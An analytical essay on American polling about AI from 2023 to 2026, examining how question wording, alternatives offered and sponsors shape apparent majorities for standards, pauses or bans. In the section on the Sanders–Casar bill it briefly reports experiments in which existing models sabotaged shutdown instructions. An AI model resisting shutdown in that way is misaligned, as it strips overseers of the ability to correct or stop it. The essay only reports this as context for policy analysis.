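People can have a view of a subject they know little about. In the summer of 2023, 33% of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI, 56% a little and 10% nothing, according to Pew Research Center (2023), and nearly all of them could say whether it concerned or excited them. By the summer of 2026, three-quarters told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard at least a moderate amount. Those who hadn't used AI in the past month were the most negative about its impact (54%, against 29% of heavy users) and also the most often unsure (15%, against 5%). That isn't a good reason to dismiss their answers. People may avoid AI because they distrust it, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) suggests that using it raises people's confidence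 considerably faster than their knowledge. Non-users' answers don't show, however, what they would think if they knew more.

### From 2023 to 2026

The 72% who wanted to slow AI down in 2023 can hardly be compared with the 64% who called it too fast in 2026, so the two figures don't show that the public has calmed down. YouGov asked voters on an opt-in panel what they wanted to happen, while AP-NORC asked a random sample of all adults to judge the present pace, and offered a middle answer. The 2023 result may also be a composite of two questions that AI Impacts lists separately from the institute's polling. In one, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. In the other, 72% wanted to slow down and 12% wanted to go faster.

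The choice of starting point can even reverse the trend. When the pollster Public First offered Americans a middle option in 2023, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. Someone who compared that poll with AP-NORC's would conclude that demand for caution had nearly doubled.

Asking the same question repeatedly over time gives much better evidence. Since December 2022, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned or more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in the first survey to 52% by August 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The jump came in the months after the release of ChatGPT, when many people first saw what a chatbot could do. That looks like a disposition turning into a view, which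 has lasted for three years through a large increase in chatbot use.

The disposition appears to be older. *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, reports that 83% of Americans agreed in 2018 that AI "requires careful management", and 91% agreed in 2023. But most people would probably agree with that statement about almost any powerful technology.

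Other repeated questions show less consistent trends. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points from two years before. But *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that the share who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years to around four in ten. Together, these results support the claim that widespread unease has persisted since 2023, but not that it has grown steadily or that worry is always the majority answer.

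Individuals can also change their minds without changing Pew's total, if as many people become worried as stop worrying. Something like this happened between age groups, so the majority is the same size as it was in 2023 but is not made up of the same people. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%.

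### Who makes up the majority

Two polls from 2026 found opposite relationships between age and concern about AI. In June the AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with every age group, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. In September AP-NORC found that 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

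The polls' different questions can't be the whole explanation. Later in June, the Pew Research Center asked a random sample a question very similar to the institute's and found almost no difference between the youngest (55%) and the oldest (59%). The institute's 32-point gap is too large to be sampling error, so the most probable cause is its sample of likely voters from opt-in panels. Andrew Mercer, Courtney Kennedy and Scott Keeter (2024), in *Online Opt-In Polls Can Produce Misleading Results*, found that such panels are especially unreliable about young adults, partly because some respondents give insincere answers to collect the reward. AP-NORC's ten-point gap also deserves some caution, because it is probably not much larger than sampling error.

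Which age group seems more worried also depends on the question. Young people tend to be more pessimistic when pollsters ask what AI will do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, against 30% of those 65 and over, and the Pew Research Center found a similar age pattern when it asked about society. On the speed of development, the pattern changes with the alternative offered. When Fox asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, those under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose caution. When Fox asked in another poll whether the use of AI was moving too fast, older voters were more likely to say yes, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Perhaps older voters find the argument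 about China more persuasive. When a 2025 Harris poll asked whether companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, 91% of baby boomers agreed, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

This leaves little doubt that most people think AI is moving too fast. In AP-NORC's poll, majorities of both the youngest and the oldest adults thought so. But it is a reason not to describe that majority as a settled bloc. An activist could find a recent poll to support telling a legislator that the worried are mainly retired people, or that they are mainly students, but she should say neither.

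### Bourdieu's objection

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whose remark about spokespersons Saward quotes, had objections to polling that better samples and longer trends wouldn't have answered. In a lecture published in 1973 as *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, he argued that polls falsely assume that everyone can produce an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He said the questions instead reflect the interests of those who pay for the polls. In his view, adding up the answers creates the impression of a collective will, which politicians can invoke much as their predecessors invoked God. He thought that political opinions in the full sense belong to groups that have mobilized behind them, and that most other people have only dispositions they haven't put into words.

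His third point fits the AI Policy Institute rather well. In 2023, the institute announced that the field lacked an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would fill that role. It also said it would use its findings to press lawmakers to act. An organization with those aims decides which questions the public gets to answer, and it then counts people who had never thought about losing control of AI as a majority on the matter.

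But organizations with no such agenda have found similar results on the general question. Close to 64% of respondents in both Pew and AP-NORC polls think AI is moving too fast, as do 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). A sponsor's interests can't explain why sponsors with different interests got similar results, although they all assumed that the pace of AI was worth asking about. The political scientist Sidney Verba's *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996) defends giving citizens' opinions equal weight. People with money and education are far more likely to write to a legislator or attend a protest, so a good survey represents citizens more equally than almost any other form of participation.

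Bourdieu's argument is also awkward for anyone who uses it to belittle AI safety activists. By his standard, the 300 or so people who marched in London in February 2026 had an opinion in the full sense, but the poll majority that activists cite did not.

### Two earlier hidden majorities

On 3 November 1969, less than three weeks after huge protests against the Vietnam War, President Nixon asked for the support of "the great silent majority of my fellow Americans". A Gallup telephone poll taken straight after the speech gave his claim some support, as 77% of those who had heard it approved of his plan for a gradual withdrawal. But Gallup had also found that autumn that 58% of Americans thought sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, so the protesters could have claimed a silent majority too. Some people must have belonged to both majorities, since the two figures add up to well over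 100%, even allowing for those who missed the speech.

After Nixon's "silent majority" speech, supportive telegrams and letters poured into the White House. *Mobilizing a Majority* (Thelen 2017) describes how his staff had worked to organize that response, so it is hard to know how much of it would have come anyway. Many Americans were probably disposed to back a president who promised an honourable way out of Vietnam, and the speech turned that disposition into a stated view. The claim of a silent majority was therefore truer after the speech than before. Nixon also used the claim against protesters. AI safety activists are protesters themselves, so they have to explain why a majority that agrees with them stays at home.

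Research on climate change offers one explanation. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and a colleague, 2024) draws on interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of those interviewed, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would say the same, and the average guess was too low in every country. People who expected more of others were also more willing to contribute themselves. Many may therefore hold back because they wrongly believe they are in a minority, and telling them the true figure could change what they do.

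This is the strongest kind of evidence that a majority holds a view it hasn't voiced, because it measures both the view and a reason for the silence. It isn't conclusive, since people can say yes to a hypothetical payment without having to pay. If far fewer would actually pay, the pessimistic guesses may predict behaviour better than the answers do.

No comparable study of AI seems to exist. The 2026 surveys measure what Americans think about AI, but not what they believe other Americans think. Measuring this would take one more question, in which respondents estimate how many people in a hundred say that AI is moving too fast. If the average guess were near 40, activists would have good reason to say that a majority is silent because its members don't know they are a majority. If it were near 64, people would already know that most others agree with them, and their silence would need another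 explanation, perhaps that they care more about other things.

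## Whether the majority supports what the activists demand

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but someone who thinks so might want a worldwide halt, a law requiring safety tests, or just some restraint from the companies. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey helps separate these preferences, because the institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters to choose between three policies, two at a time.

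### One survey, two truthful summaries

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) give the full wording. Under "no regulation", AI developers would face no new requirements and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", the law would require companies to adopt safety and security standards for their most advanced models, including guardrails that prevent AI from "evading human control". Under the "ban", building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proved them safe.

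Voters chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and over the ban by 66% to 21%. They chose the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%. The rest were unsure. In a separate question, 82% agreed that companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they can show they control it.

Voters' support for banning more powerful AI depends on the alternative they are offered. They prefer a ban to no regulation by nearly four to one, but reject the same ban by three to one when offered a different alternative. A campaigner for the ban and an opponent can therefore each cite a real result to a legislator without mentioning the alternative voters were offered.

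The 82% doesn't settle the argument, because that question was about AI smarter than humans. Next year's models may well be more powerful than today's without reaching that level, so a voter can consistently want companies to hold off on smarter-than-human AI but let them build more powerful models. At least 48% of voters must have answered this way, since 82% agreed with the statement and 66% preferred standards to the ban. The ban in the survey resembles PauseAI's demand, while the statement is closer to what ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute are asking for.

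### The majority's ranking

The three results give a consistent ranking, with mandatory standards first, the temporary ban second and no regulation last. Such a ranking wasn't guaranteed, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every individual voter is consistent, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed. Mandatory standards beat both alternatives head to head, so voting theorists would call them a Condorcet winner.

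Standards would probably also win a vote among all three options. Including the unsure, 22% of voters did not choose standards over no regulation, and 34% did not choose them over the ban. Even if no one was in both groups, that leaves 44% who preferred standards to both alternatives. The ban could get at most 34%, and only if everyone unsure between it and standards chose it.

The electorate as a whole ranks standards first, the ban second and no regulation last, but most voters may not share that full ranking. Because 66% prefer standards to the ban and 63% prefer the ban to no regulation, anywhere from 29% to 63% of voters could hold both preferences. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) breaks down the answers by traits such as party, education and age, which doesn't narrow the range.

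Pairwise choices also don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. A voter who ranks the ban second may think it nearly as good as standards, or nearly as bad as no regulation. She might have preferred something the survey didn't include, such as standards for ordinary models and a ban on superintelligence. That combination is close to what some activists want.

The most relevant pairing depends on what Congress can realistically pass. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing and accepted the companies' promise to police themselves, so current federal policy is closer to "no regulation" than to mandatory standards. Campaigners could fairly cite the 63% if a ban were the only alternative to that policy. The 21% would be more relevant once a workable standards bill had a chance of passing, which gives opponents of a ban a good reason to support standards.

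Activists can reasonably reply to the 66% that the standards option included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, and many activists believe nobody knows how to build these for very powerful systems. If they are right, a law that strictly enforced this requirement would halt development too. The survey had no question about what should happen if companies couldn't meet the standards, although the 82% suggests that most voters would want companies to wait, at least when the system was smarter than humans. But this doesn't mean that supporters of standards support a ban. They chose the policy that lets development continue if the safeguards work, and most of them probably expected the safeguards to work.

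### Why second place is less secure

Other polling has confirmed that Americans prefer standards to a ban, but not that they prefer a ban to no regulation. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, found that Americans preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%, as The Greek Courier (2026) reports, close to the AI Policy Institute's 66% to 21%. But when the choice was between a ban and unregulated development, 30% chose the ban and 34% chose unregulated development.

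The wording probably explains much of the difference. A ban on further research sounds broad and permanent, and would presumably stop the research that might make AI safe. The ban the AI Policy Institute described was temporary, applied only to more powerful systems, and let research continue. The institute's "no regulation" option was also unattractive, since it made users responsible for everything and mentioned no benefit. So it is safer to conclude only that most voters prefer a temporary, conditional ban to an unattractive version of no regulation.

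The AI Policy Institute asked a similar question in January 2025, when 48% preferred banning more powerful systems and 18% preferred no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. By June 2026, support for the ban had risen 15 points while support for no regulation had hardly changed, so most of the gain appears to have come from people who had been unsure. The parties also moved apart, with support for the ban rising from 47% to 73% among Democrats and from 48% to 56% among Republicans. The two samples may not be strictly comparable, but a change of this size among Democrats is unlikely to be noise.

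### Two different figures of 64%

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll seems more favourable to a prohibition, but press reports have cited two different results from it, both 64%. Axios reported that 64% of Americans wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. Transformer's figure combines the 30% who answered "never" on superhuman AI with the 34% who would wait until it was safe and controllable.

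The pollster's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), shows that these were separate questions. In the first, respondents rated how strongly they supported or opposed several approaches to "advanced AI", including an immediate pause until safety is proven. In the second, they gave one overall position on superhuman AI, which the pollster had described to them as far exceeding the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The totals match by coincidence. At least 28% of respondents must have been in both groups, and the real overlap is surely larger, but the poll doesn't show that the two groups were the same people.

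Coincidences like this are common because so many polls find majorities of roughly two-thirds. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, lists favourable polls in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026), including one in which 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. The four figures measure support for different things, so they don't confirm one another, though a campaigner could cite them as if they did.

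The pause question is the weaker evidence, because respondents could support as many approaches as they liked. While 64% supported an immediate pause, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% supported both, even though development can't stop and continue slowly at the same time. These respondents may have meant that either policy would be an improvement, which doesn't show that they would choose the pause.

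The question about superhuman AI is more informative because people had to choose a position. A majority said it should not be built yet, which is close to the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute called for later that month. But the institute's statement also required strong public buy-in before anyone lifted the prohibition, while the 34% had asked only for control and safety. Support for a permanent ban was 30%.

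The Future of Life Institute counted 5% as supporting "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but that was its interpretation of their answer that they wanted advanced AI "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette classed 16% as "bought in" to superhuman AI, a group that includes both these people and those who wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes. Development through normal business processes is arguably a better description of what companies are doing now. On this reading, about 16% supported the status quo, still a small minority.

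Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026) reports the figure in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, under a heading that describes voters as "opposed to superintelligent AI". But if opinion still divides as it did in 2025, about half of those opponents would accept superintelligence once it was shown to be safe.

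### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Two polls taken within days of each other in September 2026 show how much people's answers depend on whether they can choose something between stopping and carrying on. The research firm Public First, polling for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asked 2,064 American adults whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or continue it. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% chose to pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%, while Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

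On 16 September YouGov began interviewing 2,051 adults for CBS News. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that they wanted to slow AI down, and that very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States needed to develop AI to stay competitive, and to do so faster than China. Opinion is unlikely to have changed much in a day. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably choose "slow down" if it were an option, and a pause also sounds less final than stopping completely.

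Activists who want AI to slow down can cite both polls, but those who want it to halt should cite only the first and mention that the alternative it offered was to continue. The CBS News poll is a particular problem for anyone proposing that the United States pause alone, since most respondents wanted to stay ahead of China. It is less of a problem for PauseAI's ultimate goal, a treaty that also binds China.

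Public First put the same choice to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Across all six countries, support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain, the only country where it exceeded half, while between 30.6% and 39.8% chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll, nevertheless says that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause. Politico's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, more accurately says "nearly half" of Americans.

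The pause option in that poll also included a reason, that AI is already good enough. Someone might want a pause without believing that AI is good enough, or believe it without worrying much about the risks. Public First also began its interviews the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, so the results may partly reflect a reaction to that news.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features independently to estimate how much each one affected people's choices, which made it harder for one attractive phrase to determine the result. People chose proposals that put safety first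 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China.

This is good evidence that the preference for safety isn't just an artefact of campaigners' questions, though Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test a pause or a ban. Their results are less encouraging for a treaty, which would need both the United States and China. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

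### The poll on the Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had announced the week before. Common Dreams describes the bill as a temporary pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligent programs. It reports that 68% of those polled supported the bill and 25% opposed it, and that 63% of Republicans supported it. The article names no client for the poll.

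The question covered the whole bill, so the result can't show which parts voters like, even though it looks like the best evidence that they want a ban. The pause would last until a new regulator had set safety rules, so a voter who mainly wanted rules could support the bill for that reason. Respondents could also only support or oppose one proposal, with no milder option. The result is therefore comparable to the AI Policy Institute's finding that 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, and it doesn't contradict the finding that 66% preferred standards to a ban.

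The bill also goes further than that description suggests. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists prison terms of up to 20 years for people who violate it and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The ban would cover systems that surpass human intelligence and also those with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". The AI Policy Institute's report cites experiments in which existing models sabotaged shutdown instructions, so the ban might apply to some systems people already use. Voters could support a ban on superintelligence without wanting it to cover those systems.

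The following table compares how people answered when one of the options was to ban or pause development.

| Poll | Option to ban or pause | Alternative | Chose ban or pause | Chose alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
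| Searchlight Institute | Ban | Unregulated development | 30% | 34% |
| Searchlight Institute | Ban on further research | Regulation | 18% | 62% |
| Public First for Politico, US adults, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks | Continue development | 48% | 31% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause and superintelligence ban | Oppose the bill | 68% | 25% |

Support ranges from 18% to 68%, and both of the lowest figures come from questions that offered regulation as the alternative.

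### When the claimant writes the questions

Organizations that want something from legislators paid for or conducted several of these polls. They decide what to ask, how to describe the options and which results to emphasize, so they can get favorable answers without falsifying anything.

In 2024, both supporters and opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, could cite polls in their favour. The AI Policy Institute ran several polls that summer and found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, published a poll with 28% in favour and 46% against. In its question, the Chamber warned of a new state agency and of fines on small startups that could reach tens of millions of dollars, although the bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train.

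Activists' questions can be slanted too. TIME reported a 2024 survey in which the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach, but the wording favored that answer, since few people would describe their own preference as careless. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Voters of both parties agreed that ordinary Americans, and not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide how AI develops. The reference to billionaires made that answer likely. Still, a sponsored poll doesn't always produce the most convenient figure. In the same poll, only half of voters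 thought AI was moving too fast, well below AP-NORC's 64%.

The AI Policy Institute's polling is part of a lobbying effort. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), the institute's release on its January polling, the president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network said "we need AI legislation now" and referred to "our polling". That doesn't make the release wrong, but readers should treat it as evidence from one side of the debate.

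The institute defends its June 2026 survey by pointing out that it published the full wording and results, and that majorities supported oversight under all eight framings. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. Publication is a safeguard because it lets outsiders check the institute's claims against its questions, and some of those claims fail that check.

The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the three questions that compare standards, a ban and no regulation in pairs did not. The standards option mentions bioweapons and loss of control but no cost, such as slower innovation, and the no-regulation option mentions no benefit. The institute also writes that the widest partisan gap in the study is 11 points, on export controls, but its own topline results show a 17-point gap on the choice between a ban and no regulation.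 In a heading, it writes that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but only 61% of Republicans chose government-led standards over company-led ones. These errors all make support for regulation look more solid or more bipartisan than it is.

The eight framings are a weaker test than they seem. The institute wrote all of them, and a sceptic of regulation might have written a more appealing alternative. Every respondent also apparently answered all eight, since the toplines give a reduced sample size for questions that only some respondents received, and give none for these. Someone who chose safety review once may have chosen it again just to be consistent. A stricter test would have shown each version to a separate random group, or let an opponent of regulation write half of the questions.

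Some of the institute's other questions did include opposing arguments. When it told voters that mandatory safety testing before release could slow innovation and give the government too much control, 71% still supported a testing bill and 13% opposed it. Searchlight found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted regulation for safety and privacy even if it slowed American AI development compared with China's. University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents found the argument about harm to innovation persuasive but went on to favour all five regulatory proposals. Gallup found majorities for regulation and independent testing among people who wanted the United States to advance in AI.

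The preference for rules over a halt also appears in polling on data-center construction. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, a message about building data centers with protections for consumers and the environment had a net score of +44, while one about slowing or stopping construction had +4. The AI Policy Institute had found the same pattern in its own questions about data centers. Because pollsters with different sponsors and different questions keep finding this preference, one sponsor's wording is not a good explanation for it.

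### What most people would support

Binding safety standards have by far the best evidence of majority support. In polls from several organizations, Americans prefer them to both no regulation and a ban, and a majority still supports them when pollsters mention the costs. An activist who asks only for mandatory testing and safeguards can say that most Americans agree with her, though she should add that they have endorsed the general policy, not the details of any particular bill.

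A majority also supports holding off on superhuman AI until developers can show that it is safe. The 82% in the AI Policy Institute's survey probably overstates this support, because it comes from an agree/disagree question. The Future of Life Institute's 64% is a better estimate because respondents could choose other positions. The Los Angeles Times reports an AP-NORC finding that about eight in ten adults think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. That finding supports the aim but not any particular way of achieving it. No pollster discussed here asked people to choose between a conditional prohibition on superhuman AI and mandatory standards without one, so ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute can claim majority support for waiting, but they can't yet say that voters prefer their policy to the milder one.

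Support for a pause on all systems stronger than today's depends on the alternative. Most voters would choose a pause over the AI Policy Institute's description of no regulation, nearly half of Americans would choose it over continued development, and about a fifth would choose it over standards. PauseAI's 2024 statement that the American public "strongly supports a pause" is therefore too strong for the 2026 evidence. It would be accurate to say that many Americans would accept a pause if the government would otherwise do nothing.

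Thirty percent of people support a permanent ban on superintelligence when they can choose a conditional one instead. The Data for Progress poll suggests that a bill containing a permanent ban could still be popular, particularly if it also included safety rules. Activists can cite that poll to support the bill, but it doesn't show that most people want superintelligence to stay banned even if someone proves it safe.

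Evidence of public support is thinnest for an international treaty to halt development. The closest question in the AI Policy Institute's survey asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, a much milder form of cooperation. The institute warned voters that such agreements could constrain American companies while China continued without restrictions, and 55% were in favour, with 26% against. That was the lowest support for any proposal that the institute asked voters simply to support or oppose, and among Republicans it was just under half.

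## Whether the majority worries about the same things

People can want the same policy for different reasons. A parent may want AI slowed down because of what chatbots do to children, and a PauseAI volunteer because she thinks AI could kill everyone. Critics accuse activists of hiding this difference by presenting common worries about jobs, children, faked videos and data centers to legislators as fear of extinction or of losing control of AI.

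The dispute goes back to the first polls. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* took the AI Policy Institute's 2023 results as a call to slow down. But it also reported that 82% of voters didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and quoted Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research center, who thought people had learned this distrust from a decade of crises caused by technology. She also complained that OpenAI asked for rules on "artificial general intelligence" or on models above some threshold, which would leave out everything it was already selling. If West is right about where the distrust comes from, a law that covers only future systems would do little to reduce it.

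Activists can mislead people about why the majority is worried without lying. Suppose an activist tells a senator that most Americans want AI slowed down because it could end humanity. Most Americans may well want AI slowed down, and it may well be able to end humanity, but the senator will assume that this risk is the public's reason for wanting it slowed.

### The AP-NORC poll

AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, is a useful test because it also asked how important various goals should be for the government. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the poll, says 81% considered it important to keep AI under human control. About as many called protecting workers extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times. Most people also gave that rating to limiting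 environmental harm and to growing the economy. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and 45% gave it to competing with China.

Democrats and Republicans agreed about workers and human control but not about pace. Among Democrats, 76% thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans, who also gave more weight to the economy and to China. Pointer reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. That leaves room for someone else to speak for the worried, though people who distrust both parties don't necessarily trust activists.

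The poll's respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them extremely important. About eight in ten gave that rating to each of the two leading goals, so at least six in ten must have given it to both. This is good evidence against the view that people who worry about jobs don't care about human control, but it doesn't show which they care about more. Someone who calls both goals extremely important may think about her job every day and about runaway AI only when a pollster brings it up. She may also consider human control important without believing that it is in danger, just as most people would want the government to prevent a nuclear war even if they didn't expect one.

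Separate ratings are more informative when they measure how serious people think each risk is. In October 2026 ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked a random sample of adults about several possible consequences of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 33% that humans would go extinct. So at least 32% of adults saw a high risk to jobs but not a high risk of extinction. An activist who cites everyone worried about jobs as evidence of fear for humanity's survival is wrong about at least roughly half of them.

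The third of the country that sees a high risk of extinction is still a lot of people. Politico's September poll found a similar share. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports that 20% of respondents called the risk "significant" and 17% called it "almost certain". The headline figure of 63% who saw at least a moderate risk also includes the 26% who chose "moderate", a word respondents could interpret very differently.

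### What people put first

A pollster writing for the Foundation for American Innovation in July 2026 asked voters to choose which worried them more, AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards the economy. She published no percentages, so the lean may have been slight. She also found that job displacement was voters' second-biggest worry about AI, just behind whether they could trust and rely on the models.

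When pollsters offer a longer list of concerns, the top answer depends heavily on what the list includes. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss. Job loss might have come first if the pollster had offered only one electricity option, or none. Fraud led in a JL Partners survey, in which 37% put it among their top three concerns, according to the blog post *Rising Concerns Over AI Scams and Their Impact* (2026). Job loss led in Anthropic's own survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, at 64%. In the same survey, 56% feared losing the ability to think for themselves and 52% feared misinformation, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Coinlive called job loss the "top" fear of 64%, but the three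 figures add up to 172%, so people must have been able to name more than one fear.

Letting people answer in their own words avoids limiting them to a preset list of worries. The Pew Research Center did this in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, described in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). A chapter of that report, *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), reports that 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew asked this group for their main reason, and New Space Economy (2025) gives the breakdown. The most common theme was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships (27%), followed by misinformation (18%), loss of human control (17%), malicious uses such as scams (11%), and job loss (only 9%).

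These answers support the activists more than any other ranking does, since nearly twice as many people raised loss of control, unprompted, as raised jobs. But the people who raised loss of control were 17% of a group that made up 57% of adults, or about 10% of all adults. The figure for jobs may also be low because the question asked about risks to society, not to respondents' own lives. In another open-ended survey, Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, job loss was the leading theme among voters of all parties, followed by the erosion of truth.

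Loss of control doesn't come first in any of these surveys, but it isn't a fringe concern. Critics who say people's real worry is jobs also claim more than the evidence supports, because fraud, electricity bills and the decline of human thinking have each come first in at least one survey.

In April 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and estimated that 4% considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. People's everyday worry about AI was less closely related to whether they expected extinction than to whether they expected AI to do more harm than good overall. However, people who thought extinction more likely over the next 50 years were also more likely to support a pause, so fear of extinction did account for some of the support.

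Rethink Priorities also asked people what percentage of others believed extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, but the true figure was about 9%. In the climate research, by contrast, people underestimated how many others agreed with them. The finding covers one belief in 2023, not the wider wish to slow AI down, but it doesn't support the idea that a large group feared extinction and kept quiet because its members thought they were alone.

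### Jobs and data centers

Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than worry about losing their own. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27% of workers surveyed by Gallup worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Much of the worry about jobs is therefore about the country, which makes it closer to the activists' concern than a purely selfish worry would be.

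Worry about AI still leads people to different policies. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports a poll in which 70% of lower-wage workers said they would stop the development of AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs. None of the activist groups' main demands would do that, because they all depend on whether a system is dangerous or how powerful it is, and a harmless system can eliminate jobs too.

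Even more people oppose data centers, but their reasons have less to do with AI safety. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March in which 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. By October, opposition was at 72% in the ABC News poll. These local concerns are reasons to build a data center elsewhere or make its owner pay for the power, but neither change would prevent someone from training a superintelligence there.

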